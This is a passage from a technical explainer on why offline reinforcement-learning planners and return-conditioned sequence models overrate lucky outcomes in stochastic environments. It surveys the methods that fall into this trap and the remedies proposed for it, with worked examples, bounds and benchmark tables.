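Yang and colleagues' first experiment used two slot machines. The better one pays 1 with probability $1-p$, but the agent that generated the data played it only a fraction $p$ of the time. The worse one pays 1 with probability $p$, and the agent played it the rest of the time. Wins on the two machines are therefore equally common in the data, each with probability $p(1-p)$, so a model asked for a return of 1 plays each machine half of the time, whatever $p$ is. With $p = 0.1$ it earns 0.5 on average, against 0.9 for always playing the better machine. Trained on 1,000 plays, Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result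 for every value of $p$ tested, from 0.1 to 0.5.

In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a slippery grid and sometimes slides sideways. Yang and colleagues recorded a trained agent and replaced some of its actions with random ones. With 30% random actions, Decision Transformer, the baseline and Dichotomy of Control did about equally well. With 50%, Dichotomy of Control was ahead at every level of slipperiness, and with 70%, the other two were hardly better than plain imitation. Dichotomy of Control also generally beat Decision Transformer on simulated robots with noisy actions, most clearly on harder tasks such as the humanoid. The baseline improved on Decision Transformer there too, so the robot results don't show that the exact form of the constraint caused the improvement.

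### When asking for a recorded return is sound

Return conditioning does work under some conditions, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues state them precisely. Episodes last $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$, each action has its usual result. At least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes from each starting state had the requested return, and the program lowers the request by each reward received. Then

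$$\text{requested return} - \text{average return earned} \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

The left side is the amount by which the requested return exceeds the policy's average return. In a deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is 0, so the policy earns at least the requested return on average. If the user asks for the best achievable return and that return occurs in the data, the policy is optimal.

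The guarantee weakens quickly as $\epsilon$ grows. For episodes of 10 steps, if a tenth of the recordings have the requested return, $\epsilon = 0.001$ limits the optimism to 1.2. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ the limit is 12, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return is 10.

The amount of randomness matters relative to the share of the data that reached the target. The slot machines come from the paper by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who use them to show that the bound can't improve by more than a constant factor. When $p$ is tiny, both machines are almost deterministic, yet the model still plays the worse machine half of the time. The requested return is about as rare in the data as a lucky win, because the recorded agent hardly ever played the better machine. Requesting a different return doesn't help, since the only other return in the data is 0, and requesting 0 leads to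 the worse machine almost every time.

Asking for a high return can also fail in a deterministic environment if the data have poor coverage, meaning too few examples of good behavior. In one example with two routes, the better route gives a higher return only if the agent keeps choosing an action that the recorded agent took a tenth of the time. If the worse route can achieve the requested return, the model is more likely to take that route. With 20-step episodes, fewer than one recorded episode in ten billion would have a return high enough to make the model choose the better route. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also compared methods on standard robot and maze datasets, where methods that learn values usually did better. None of those tasks had random dynamics, so the gap reflects coverage and the difficulty of combining parts of different episodes.

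*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) explains how the slot machines differ from the 1% gamble. If the only possible returns are 0 and 1, the probability of a return of 1 after an action is that action's average return, so the Bayes formula weights actions in proportion to their average returns. On the slot machines with $p = 0.1$, this raises the average return from the recorded agent's 0.18 to 0.5, still well below 0.9. The paper proves that conditioning on success is a cautious improvement of this kind whenever "success" matches the quantity that the user cares about, and it traces the failures due to luck to cases where the two differ. Asking for 100 when the goal is a high average is such a case. By this reasoning, Decision Transformer scored only 0.57 in the simplified 2048, where every game pays 0 or 1, because it improved too little, not because it chose bad gambles.

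### Learning from one's own lucky successes

Collecting new data does not always correct these errors. In upside-down reinforcement learning, the agent receives a command such as "reach this state in one step", acts, and then trains on its own episodes as if it had intended whatever it reached. It then repeats the process with the updated policy. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) proved in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* that this need not lead to the best policy, and can make an optimal one worse.

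Their example has two actions and two goals. Action A leads to goal 0 with probability 0.6 and to goal 1 otherwise, and action B does the reverse. The best policy takes A when told to reach goal 0 and B when told to reach goal 1, and it succeeds 60% of the time. If an agent starts with this policy and receives each command 500 times, it reaches goal 0 in 300 of the episodes with A and 200 of the episodes with B. When it trains on the episodes that reached goal 0, it learns to take A only 60% of the time for that goal. Its success rate falls to $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$, barely better than the 50% from choosing at random. Further rounds of training give the same policy, because A and B remain equally common overall.

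If each action works 99% of the time, the success rate falls only from 99% to about 98%. A follow-up, *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025), proved more generally that policies and success rates change continuously as a deterministic environment becomes slightly random. A little randomness therefore does little harm if the starting behaviour stays fixed. The slot machines are compatible with this because the recorded agent's habits there became more extreme as the randomness shrank.

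### Return conditioning in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work changes how the network receives the requested return. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) reports that feeding the network the whole history of returns-to-go is unnecessary and harms performance. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* also supplies the return outside the sequence of tokens. These changes can make training easier or the network smaller, but the model still learns which actions came before a recorded return. With enough data, it would gamble a third of the time in the example from Paster and colleagues.

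*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) chooses the request automatically, asking at every step for the highest return recorded from the current state. In a deterministic environment, some recorded sequence of actions reliably achieves that return, so the agent can combine the best parts of different episodes. Where chance matters, the highest recorded return can be the result of luck. In the example with the 1% gamble, the method would ask for 100 and earn 1 on average, while an ordinary request for 10 earns 10. The guarantee that the method does at least as well as ordinary return conditioning therefore can't extend to environments like that one. Liu and colleagues tested it on a simulated moving point and on standard robot and maze tasks, which are deterministic or close to it.

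Luck is a more serious problem when the request includes a safety limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that receive both a desired return and a desired total cost, where cost stands for harm such as collisions. Suppose a shortcut returns 10 at no cost nine times out of ten but otherwise causes a crash with a cost of 100, while a slower road always returns 8 at no cost. A model asked for a return of 10 and a cost of 0 always takes the shortcut because no other recorded behaviour matches the request, even though the shortcut's average cost is 10.

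Bai and colleagues extend the bound from Brandfonbrener and colleagues to this setting. The gap between request and result again grows with the randomness and the rarity of the requested combination. Their remedy gives more weight to recordings with a good balance of return and cost, and adds learned values and a penalty on estimated cost to the training loss. The penalty could in principle steer the model away from the shortcut, since an estimated average cost includes the crashes. The experiments test one policy under several cost limits on DSRL, a benchmark for learning safe behaviour from recordings. They don't vary the amount of chance, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from handling luck.

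Two other methods address luck more directly by checking actions against learned averages. One is the critic-guided Decision Transformer, described in *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (2026). It first trains a network to predict the average return of an action given the episode so far, then uses that network to guide the policy. The paper is unusual in comparing offline methods on a problem chosen for its randomness.

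The other is Doctor, from *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Doctor draws several targets near the requested one, generates an action for each, and takes the action whose learned value is closest to the request. In the gambling example, the sure payment has a value of 1 and the first gamble has a value of −2.5, so a request for 1 leads to the sure payment.

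This works only if the learned values are plain averages. Doctor's loss has a setting $\nu$, which gives an average at 0.5 and leans towards better results above that. For the 1% gamble, the value it would learn is the number $e$ that solves

$$\nu \times 0.01 \times (100 - e) \;=\; (1-\nu) \times 0.99 \times e$$

With $\nu = 0.5$ this is 1, the true average. With $\nu = 0.9$ it is 8.3, still below the guaranteed 10. With $\nu = 0.95$ it is 16.1, so a user who asks for a high return gets the gamble again.

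Pei and colleagues tested Doctor on the usual near-deterministic robot tasks and on EpiCare, a simulated clinical benchmark in which treatments can cause adverse events. On EpiCare, changing the requested return moved a single trained policy between cautious and aggressive treatment. The robot tests measured how closely the returns matched the requests, but mainly to study targets that are rare in the data, so they don't show whether Doctor's value check also removes the effect of luck.

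## Why does searching over whole predicted trajectories pick lucky futures?

Decision Transformer copies the actions that came before high returns in its training data, and some of those returns were lucky. Trajectory Transformer generates its own episodes and follows the highest-scoring one. Each generated episode contains the environment's responses as well as the agent's actions, so a high score can come from good actions or lucky responses. The search therefore favours luck even if the model assigns every response the correct probability.

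### Beam search, step by step

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) adds a discounted return-to-go to the state, action and reward at each step, and replaces every number with one of 100 tokens.

Language software often uses beam search to find a probable sentence. It extends several partial sentences by one word, keeps the most probable results (the "beam") and repeats. Janner and colleagues kept this procedure but ranked the sequences by reward:

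1. The program starts from the current state and the last few steps.
2. It extends each sequence in the beam by a whole step, with an action, a reward, a return-to-go and a next state, all drawn from the transformer's predictions.
3. It scores each sequence by adding up its predicted rewards and its latest predicted return-to-go.
4. It keeps the 256 best sequences and discards the others.
5. After 15 steps, it carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and starts again.

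The bias toward lucky futures arises when the program discards sequences. Suppose a car must pass a row of crossings. Driving straight through gains 10 if the side road is clear, which it is 80% of the time. Otherwise the car crashes, which loses 100 and ends the drive. Stopping to look always gains 8. Driving through is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 100 = -12$ on average, so the car should always stop.

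With an exact model and a beam of two, the search starts with three possible sequences: "through, clear" scores 10, "stop" scores 8 and "through, crash" scores −100. It keeps the first two. By the third crossing, the top-scoring sequence is three clear roads in a row, with a predicted return of 30, against 24 for stopping each time. But driving through all three earns −29 on average. Replanning doesn't help, because the search makes the same choice at every crossing.

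Beam search easily finds even very lucky sequences. Fifteen clear crossings in a row have a probability of 3.5%, so if we sample ten complete episodes of driving through, there is only a 30% chance that any of them is crash-free. Beam search needs just one clear crossing at a time. If it tries driving through ten times at each step and keeps the best result, the chance that all ten tries at a given step end in a crash is about one in ten million.

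Janner and colleagues' default settings limit this selection. The search samples actions from the most likely 20% of tokens, but always takes the most likely token for the next state. It therefore can't pick a favourable response, but it still treats the most likely one as certain. It still drives through the crossings, because a clear road is the most likely response. If the road were clear only 40% of the time, the default search would predict a crash and stop, while a search that sampled next states would still drive through. These two searches make the same errors as the most-likely-outcome and all-outcomes versions of FF-Replan, respectively.

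Across nine datasets of simulated walking robots, Trajectory Transformer scored an average of 78.9, against 77.6 for conservative Q-learning and 74.7 for Decision Transformer. Those simulators are deterministic, so the agent can rely on any response the model predicts correctly. Janner and colleagues also note that their planner samples actions from the same model as states, which keeps its plans close to the recorded behaviour and makes it harder to exploit errors in the model. As with the two gambles, staying close to recorded behaviour does not protect the planner against chance.

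### Weighting trajectories by reward

To justify ranking by reward, Janner and colleagues refer to planning as inference, which turns the choice of actions into a question about probabilities. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a yes-or-no variable $\mathcal{O}_t$ to every step. It means "this step was optimal" and is true with probability $\exp(r(s_t, a_t))$. The planner then works out which trajectories $\tau$ are probable, given that every step was optimal:

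$$p(\tau \mid \mathcal{O}_{1:T}) \;\propto\; \Big[p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big]\, \exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

In a deterministic environment, the bracket is the same for every trajectory that can happen from a given start, so the trajectory with the highest reward is the most probable. In a stochastic one, the exponential raises the probability of a whole trajectory, including the parts that the agent doesn't control. Splitting the result back into steps gives a new policy but also new dynamics:

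$$p(s' \mid s, a, \mathcal{O}) = \frac{p(s' \mid s, a)\, e^{V(s')}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(s')}\big]} \qquad\qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(s')}\big]$$

$V$ is the value of a state and $Q$ is the value of an action, both calculated by this method. The expectations use the true probabilities of the next state.

At a single crossing, with the payoff as the value of what follows, driving through gets $\ln(0.8\,e^{10} + 0.2\,e^{-100}) \approx 9.78$, which is more than the 8 for stopping. The implied probability of a clear road rises from 0.8 to almost exactly 1. The penalty for this change is only $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$, the same kind of penalty as in the FF-Replan variant that penalized improbable effects. Levine describes the result as risk-seeking. In this calculation, the agent can change the dynamics, with a penalty that depends on how far they move from the true ones, and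 the penalty for removing a rare disaster is small.

The size of the error depends on the scale of the rewards. If we multiply them by a number $\eta$ before taking the exponential and divide the result by $\eta$ afterwards, the estimated value of driving through is 9.78 with $\eta = 1$, 7.77 with $\eta = 0.1$ and −4.3 with $\eta = 0.01$. It approaches the true −12 as $\eta$ goes to zero. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) explains that for small $\eta$ the result is roughly the average return plus $\eta/2$ times its variance, so the method prefers the riskier of two plans with the same average return.

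Levine's correction holds the dynamics fixed. The planner looks for the distribution closest to the reward-weighted one, but only among those of the form

$$q(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where it can choose the policy $\pi$ and nothing else. The value of an action becomes $r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, with an ordinary average over outcomes, as in the Bellman equation. Driving through is then worth −12. The method still chooses actions at random, in proportion to $e^{Q}$, but this affects only what the agent controls. With the tilted dynamics, the car would drive through 86% of the time. With fixed dynamics, it would do so about once in 500 million crossings.

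### Correcting the reward instead of the dynamics

Eysenbach and colleagues let the dynamics tilt and correct the reward. They train a model and a policy to maximise the same objective, and they prove that the best model for this objective is not the most accurate one. It weights every trajectory by its return $R(\tau)$, which must be positive:

$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{\int p(\tau')\,R(\tau')\,d\tau'}$$

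Suppose an action gives a reward of 9 or 1 with equal probability, so its average reward is 5. The model that maximizes the objective assigns these rewards probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a planner using its predictions alone would expect an average reward of 8.2. In this one-step case, the objective replaces the reward $R$ with $\log R + \log(p/q)$, where $p$ is the true probability of the outcome and $q$ is the model's. This gives $\log 9 + \log(0.5/0.9) = \log 5$ for the high reward and $\log 1 + \log(0.5/0.1) = \log 5$ for the low one, so the added term exactly cancels the model's optimism. For longer episodes, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that their main objective never exceeds the logarithm of the true average return, whatever the model.

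One test of this used a grid where noise pushes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. In the learned model, the noise pushed the agent towards the goal. The agent nevertheless learned to reach the real goal faster than Q-learning with a correct model, possibly because the optimistic model helped it explore. The corrected objective stayed below the true value throughout. A related method, VMBPO, maximises the exponential of the return, and its objective overestimated the true value. In a three-state problem, VMBPO chose a state with a slightly higher reward even though wind blew the agent out of it half the time, while the corrected method chose the steadier state.

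The guarantee depends on knowing $p/q$, which a second network must estimate by learning to tell real transitions from generated ones. In simulated robot tasks, the penalty discouraged exploration and lowered scores, so Eysenbach and colleagues left it out of the policy's reward, which also removed the guarantee. The robots' environments were deterministic, yet the learned models favoured good outcomes. In one task, the model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's arm before the arm had touched it. They attribute this to the networks' limited capacity, which makes even deterministic physics look random to the model.

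### Separating the driver from the traffic

Villaflor and colleagues, whose two-gamble example shows the same fault in beam search, built a planner that can't choose the environment's response. Their Separated Latent Trajectory Transformer (SPLT) models the agent's behaviour and the world separately. Each model has its own latent variable, a short code that stays the same for the whole planning horizon. A behaviour code might mean "follow closely" or "keep your distance", and a world code might mean "the oncoming car turns" or "it goes straight on".

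During training, each model's encoder reads a complete stretch of recorded driving and produces a code. The behaviour decoder learns to predict the recorded actions from its code and the events so far. The world decoder learns to predict the next states, rewards and returns from its own code, the events so far and the actions.

To plan, SPLT pairs every behaviour code $i$ with every world code $j$. For each pair, the two decoders take turns predicting an action and a response, and add up a return $\hat R_{ij}$. The planner then takes the first action of the behaviour with the best worst case, and plans again at the next step:

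$$\max_i \min_j \hat R_{ij}$$

Each code consists of up to four yes-or-no values, so there are at most $16 \times 16 = 256$ pairs of codes. The driving experiments needed only 32. Computation grows linearly with the horizon, whereas it would grow exponentially if the search branched at every step.

Because the planner tests every behaviour in every world, it can't test a risky behaviour only in the world where it works. Each behaviour is also a closed-loop policy, since each predicted action depends on the predicted traffic so far. The same behaviour can brake if the car in front brakes and speed up if it doesn't.

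Planning for the worst world can be too cautious because it ignores how likely each world is. At the crossings, the planner correctly stops, but it would also stop if the side road were clear 99.9% of the time, when driving through would be worth 9.89 on average. Planning this way also doesn't protect against a danger that none of the world codes represents.

### A car that brakes half the time

Villaflor and colleagues first tested SPLT on a simulated road where the agent drives behind another car. In half of the trials, the front car brakes hard at the last possible moment to stop just before the 70-metre mark, and in the other half it accelerates to its top speed and keeps going. The agent can't tell beforehand which will happen. It earns one point per metre travelled and loses 100 points for a crash. Each trial lasts ten seconds, long enough to travel at most 100 metres.

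The training data contained about 100,000 steps from rule-based controllers, which ranged from cautious to so aggressive that they sometimes crashed. The researchers trained each method three times and ran 100 trials per training run.

| Method | Average return | Trials without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| SPLT, worst world | 78.5 | 100% |
| SPLT, best world | 46.6 | 69% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
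| Decision Transformer, asked for the best controller's average | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, tuned request | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 68.9 | 100% |
| Imitation | 58.0 | 100% |
| Best controller in the data | 78.6 | 100% |

When conditioned on the highest return, Decision Transformer crashed every time the front car braked. Trajectory Transformer's default search did little better than imitation. When Villaflor and colleagues relaxed the filter that removes improbable tokens, the average return rose, but the car sometimes crashed because the search picked the future in which both cars continued at top speed. The default search may have been more cautious because it always takes the most likely next state, which prevents it from selecting that future.

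The second row gives the clearest evidence. That variant keeps SPLT's two models and changes only the final choice, from the worst world to the best. The average return dropped by 32 points, and 31% of trials ended in a crash. Both results came from the same predictions, so the selection rule caused the difference. No variant used the average over worlds, so the results don't show whether SPLT needs the worst case or only needs to stop choosing the best one.

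### City driving

Two harder tests used CARLA, a driving simulator. In NoCrash, the agents learned from about 300,000 steps in one town and then drove in dense traffic on 25 routes in another. Leaderboard adds lane changes, highways and pedestrians. Its training data had about 1.2 million steps, and the Leaderboard score combines route completion with collisions and traffic violations. The agents received measurements such as the distance to the next car, not camera images.

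| Method | NoCrash success | NoCrash speed (m/s) | Leaderboard score | Route completed | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 96.3% | 2.71 | 68.5 | 94.6% | 1.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 99.0% | 2.84 | 66.5 | 100.0% | 2.1 |
| Decision Transformer, tuned request | 96.0% | 2.72 | 70.4 | 97.5% | 1.5 |
| Decision Transformer, highest return | 92.0% | 2.72 | 63.4 | 96.2% | 1.7 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 89.0% | 2.67 | 55.7 | 66.2% | 3.2 |
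| Imitation | 95.3% | 2.51 | 51.7 | 95.3% | 4.6 |
| Autopilot that supplied the data | 100.0% | 2.75 | 70.1 | 100.0% | 1.4 |

On NoCrash, implicit Q-learning beat SPLT on both success and speed. It learns a value for each action from the recordings and never searches over futures. Training fits each action's value to the reward plus the value of the next state by squared error, so it averages over the traffic's responses. Villaflor and colleagues attribute its performance to its cautiously trained values and suggest combining such values with SPLT. A driving policy can therefore avoid being misled by luck without a separate world model or planning for the worst case.

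These results support the optimism explanation less firmly than the two-car test does. On NoCrash, Trajectory Transformer failed more often than plain imitation, which fits a search that assumes cooperative traffic but may have another cause. It ran with its default settings, and if those were the published ones, the search wasn't choosing among the traffic's responses. The extra failures would then have come from treating the most likely response as certain or from model error. On Leaderboard, it collided less often per kilometre than imitation, and much of its low score came from unfinished routes. Decision Transformer, conditioned on the highest return, had slightly fewer collisions than SPLT on Leaderboard, although its results varied widely between training runs.

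Tuning also complicates the comparison. Decision Transformer did best when asked for 0.86 times the highest return in the two-car test, 0.6 times on NoCrash and 0.5 times on Leaderboard. The researchers found these fractions by trying several, which a developer with only recordings couldn't do. They also tuned SPLT's settings but mostly used defaults for Trajectory Transformer and implicit Q-learning.

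On the deterministic walking robots, SPLT averaged 72.9, compared with Trajectory Transformer's 78.9. It did worst on datasets that mix many kinds of behaviour, which a few codes can't represent well.

### Searching over codes for whole stretches of behaviour

*Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents Trajectory Autoencoding Planner (TAP), which makes the search faster by replacing individual tokens with codes. An encoder compresses every three steps of an episode into one of 512 codes, and a decoder turns the current state and a list of codes back into actions, states and rewards. Beam search then looks for the best list of codes. On a simulated robot hand, TAP took about 0.05 seconds per decision, while Trajectory Transformer took 32 seconds.

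Jiang and colleagues call the codes "latent actions", and the name fits in a deterministic environment, where an agent that follows the decoded actions gets the decoded trajectory. In a stochastic environment, one code can decode to driving through and finding the road clear, and another to driving through and crashing, so a search that picks the first code chooses the state of the road as well as the actions.

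TAP does penalise improbable plans. Its score for a list of $M$ codes is

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \hat r_t + \gamma^T \hat R_T + \alpha \ln\big(\min(p(z_1, \dots, z_M \mid s_1),\, \beta^M)\big)$$

The first two terms are the predicted return. The last lowers the score of plans whose probability is below $\beta^M$, and $\alpha$ is large enough for this to outweigh any difference in return. Above that threshold, probability doesn't affect the score. TAP worked well with $\beta$ from 0.002 to 0.1. Even at 0.1, a plan of five codes avoids the penalty if its probability is at least one in 100,000, and five clear crossings in a row have a probability of 33%. The penalty therefore steers the planner away from behaviour that is rare in the recordings, but not from plans that rely on ordinary good luck. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 made TAP mostly imitate the recordings, and performance fell by 20%.

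Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that TAP doesn't distinguish the recorded agent's randomness from the environment's. They tested TAP only with deterministic dynamics and say it is unclear whether it would work unchanged in a stochastic environment.

A later planner, L-MAP, has been tested this way. In *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (2025), Luo, Pettet and colleagues change both the codes and the search. They argue that if the encoder takes the return as input, it may give the same action different codes in lucky and unlucky episodes, and the planner will then pick the lucky code. L-MAP therefore leaves the return out of the encoder's input. The decoder still has to predict the return from the code, so for "drive through" it learns to predict something close to the average return.

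L-MAP also replaces beam search with Monte Carlo tree search. For each candidate sequence of actions, it samples several continuations and averages their values. It carries out only the first action and then plans again. Luo and colleagues report that L-MAP consistently beat Trajectory Transformer, TAP, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning on simulated robots with random dynamics, and that its results were comparable or better on the deterministic versions.

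This is the most direct evidence that a trajectory planner improves when it averages over outcomes. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because L-MAP differs from TAP in its codes, its search and its way of grouping actions. L-MAP may also still favor some lucky futures. Before the tree search, it keeps only the candidates with the highest decoded returns, and with few sampled continuations per candidate, some may rank high by chance.

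### Diffusion planners

Diffusion planners generate a whole trajectory at once by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps until a plausible episode remains. *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (Killingberg and Langseth, 2026) describes the two best-known designs, one of which is Diffuser. Diffuser generates states and actions together. At every denoising step, it fixes the current state to its true value and uses a learned reward model to push the rest of the trajectory towards a higher return. This changes the predicted states as well as the actions, so the result approximates Levine's reward-weighted distribution, including its tilted dynamics.

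Decision Diffuser generates only the states and receives the desired return as an input. To strengthen the effect of the request, it combines two predictions of the noise, one made with the desired return $y$ and one without:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (w+1)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_k, k, y) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_k, k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the partly denoised trajectory at step $k$. With $w = 0$, the model generates episodes like the recorded ones that had this return, so like other return-conditioned models, it can reproduce returns that came from luck. A larger $w$ exaggerates whatever distinguishes those episodes from the rest, which can include good luck.

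A second network then infers which action leads from each generated state to the next. This inverse model has learned

$$p(a \mid s, s') \;\propto\; \beta(a \mid s)\; p(s' \mid s, a)$$

where $\beta$ is the behaviour policy. The formula says how likely an action is to explain the desired next state, but it leaves out what else that action could cause. In the usual slippery version of FrozenLake, the agent moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and slips to either side otherwise. It can reach the cell on its right by choosing right, up or down, each with probability one third. The inverse model therefore prefers whichever of the three the recorded agent used most, even if another would carry less risk of sliding into a hole.

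In Decision Diffuser's original experiments, which Killingberg and Langseth recount, the inverse model gave it an advantage over Diffuser in deterministic environments, but the advantage disappeared as randomness increased. Both planners condition whole trajectories on high returns, so the comparison can't show how much performance either loses by planning around lucky outcomes.

In one of their own experiments, on an 8×8 slippery FrozenLake, they compared a diffusion planner for discrete states with BFN-RL, their planner based on Bayesian flow networks, which refine a probability distribution in steps instead of removing noise from a sample. Both trained on 30,000 successful episodes, received the goal as an input, generated 64 steps and replanned after every action. Diffusion reached the goal in 85.5% of episodes and BFN-RL in 86.7%, a difference within the variation between training runs.

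The high success rates show that frequent replanning can make trajectory generation workable on slippery ice, where many slips do no lasting harm. But training only on successes removes every episode in which the same moves ended in a hole. The comparison included neither a method that learns average values nor the best possible policy, which is easy to compute for a grid of 64 cells. Neither this experiment nor the Decision Diffuser test, as Killingberg and Langseth describe it, varied both the randomness and how strongly generation was pushed towards high returns, and neither compared the plans' predicted returns with the returns they earned.

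## Which remedies remove the optimism, and which do not?

Developers have tried to stop planners from counting on luck at almost every step, from labelling the recordings to carrying out the plan. The Bellman equation provides a test for all these remedies because it averages over outcomes before comparing actions. A remedy removes the optimism caused by chance if the agent averages over everything the environment determines and maximises only over its own choices. It falls short if the agent still maximises over outcomes at any point, or if luck or a confounder has distorted the probabilities used in the average.

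| Remedy | Error it removes | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning action values one step at a time | Credit for lucky transitions | 99.0% success on NoCrash; mixed results in mazes with random teleporters | Values over long distances are hard to learn |
| Chance nodes in the search tree | Treating one outcome as certain | Far above MuZero in 2048 | A wider tree, so more simulations |
| Labels without luck (ESPER, Dichotomy of Control) | Imitation of lucky episodes | Average return in the gambling task rose from −0.02 to 1.0 with ESPER | Extra networks and delicate training |
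| Giving the model the agent's intended action | Confounding | Predicted and actual return agreed in the bear problem | Someone must record the intentions |
| Corrected model loss | Bias against spread-out predictions | Lowest value error in small random problems | Several model samples per prediction |
| Averaging several sampled futures | Part of the credit for lucky draws | L-MAP beat Trajectory Transformer on robots with random dynamics | Many samples for every candidate |
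| Planning for the worst outcome | All credit for good luck | SPLT never crashed in the two-car test; its best-world variant crashed in 31% of trials | Rejects good gambles |
| Re-scoring the chosen plan | The wrong forecast, but not the wrong choice | Follows from the arithmetic | Extra samples |
| Replanning after each step | Later mistakes, but not the first | FF-Replan solved every block-stacking problem but often failed on the road with flat tyres | A new plan at every step |
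| Ensembles and pessimism | Overrating of unfamiliar actions | In theory, disagreement vanishes with enough data, whatever the chance | Avoids some good but rare actions |
| More search, more data or a larger network | Model error at most | The chess agent with a hidden opponent got weaker with more search | Computation |

### Learning values one step at a time

An agent can pass this test without any model of the outcomes. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. Q-learning takes one recorded transition at a time, from a state and action to a reward and next state, and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Training minimises squared error, so when the same action has led to different next states, the learned value settles at the average:

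$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

The maximum is only over the next action, which the agent will choose after seeing $s'$. In the lamp room example, the agent therefore correctly values entering at 20 and takes the sure 25 instead.

Learning one step at a time also avoids the error in the bear problem. Each value belongs to a state that includes the bear, so the forest gets its true value of 0.5 and the agent stays at home. This fails if the recorded agent reacted to something the state leaves out. For example, a car that learns from drivers who saw the pedestrian lean would still overrate passing on the left.

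When the agent can only learn from recordings, the maximum over next actions causes another problem. It includes actions that nobody tried, and the network's values for those are guesses. The maximum tends to pick the guesses that are too high, which is model error rather than chance. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid it by never asking for the value of an unrecorded action. They estimate the value of the best recorded action with an upper expectile. The expectile of a random quantity $X$ at level $\tau$ is the number $m$ that minimises

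$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(X < m)|\,(X - m)^2\,\big]$$

At $\tau = 0.5$, the expectile is the ordinary average. At $\tau = 0.9$, results above $m$ count nine times as much as results below it. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the largest possible result.

Fitting a single function $Q$ to such an expectile fails when outcomes are random because, as Kostrikov and colleagues explain, a high target may come from a lucky transition rather than a good action. In the two gambles, action 1 pays +10 or −10 and action 2 pays 6 or 4. At $\tau = 0.9$, the value of action 1 is 8, the solution of $0.9\,(10 - m) = 0.1\,(m + 10)$. The value of action 2 is 5.8, so the agent prefers the worse action.

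Implicit Q-learning therefore keeps two functions with different losses:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[L_2^\tau\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)\big] \qquad\qquad L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\big]$$

$L_2^\tau$ is the lopsided squared error that defines the expectile. The loss for $Q$ is an ordinary squared error, so $Q$ averages over next states. The loss for $V$ gives more weight to higher values, but these are values of $Q$, which already average out the luck. The two gambles have $Q$ values of 0 and 5. If the recordings contain both actions equally often, $V$ is 4.5, just below the value of the better action.

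The program learns a policy by imitating the recorded actions, weighting each one by $\exp(\beta(Q - V))$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy favours actions with higher $Q$. With $\beta = 1$, action 2 gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of action 1, so the policy takes action 2 more than 99% of the time.

Kostrikov and colleagues proved that $V$ never exceeds the true optimal value of the best recorded action, whatever $\tau$ is. Favouring good actions therefore creates no optimism if the networks have learned perfectly. Real networks make errors, so the algorithm trains two copies of $Q$ and uses the lower estimate.

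A method that averages over chance correctly can still score lower than other methods, because its learned values can be inaccurate. Implicit Q-learning earned less than SPLT when driving behind the braking car, and conservative Q-learning, which also learns from single transitions, scored lower than ESPER in the simplified 2048.

### Mazes that punish betting on luck

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) includes a maze built to expose methods whose plans depend on luck. The benchmark covers offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recordings without rewards and must then reach any state the user names. In the "teleport" maze, an agent that enters a black hole comes out of a randomly chosen white hole, and one of the three white holes is in a dead end. In some recorded episodes a black hole was a useful shortcut, but an agent should learn to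 walk around it.

The agent is either a moving point or a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The "navigate" recordings show a noisy expert moving between random places, the "stitch" recordings contain only short walks that the agent must combine, and the "explore" recordings show random wandering. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over five goals and eight training runs. The "large" maze is the same size as the teleporter maze but has no teleporters.

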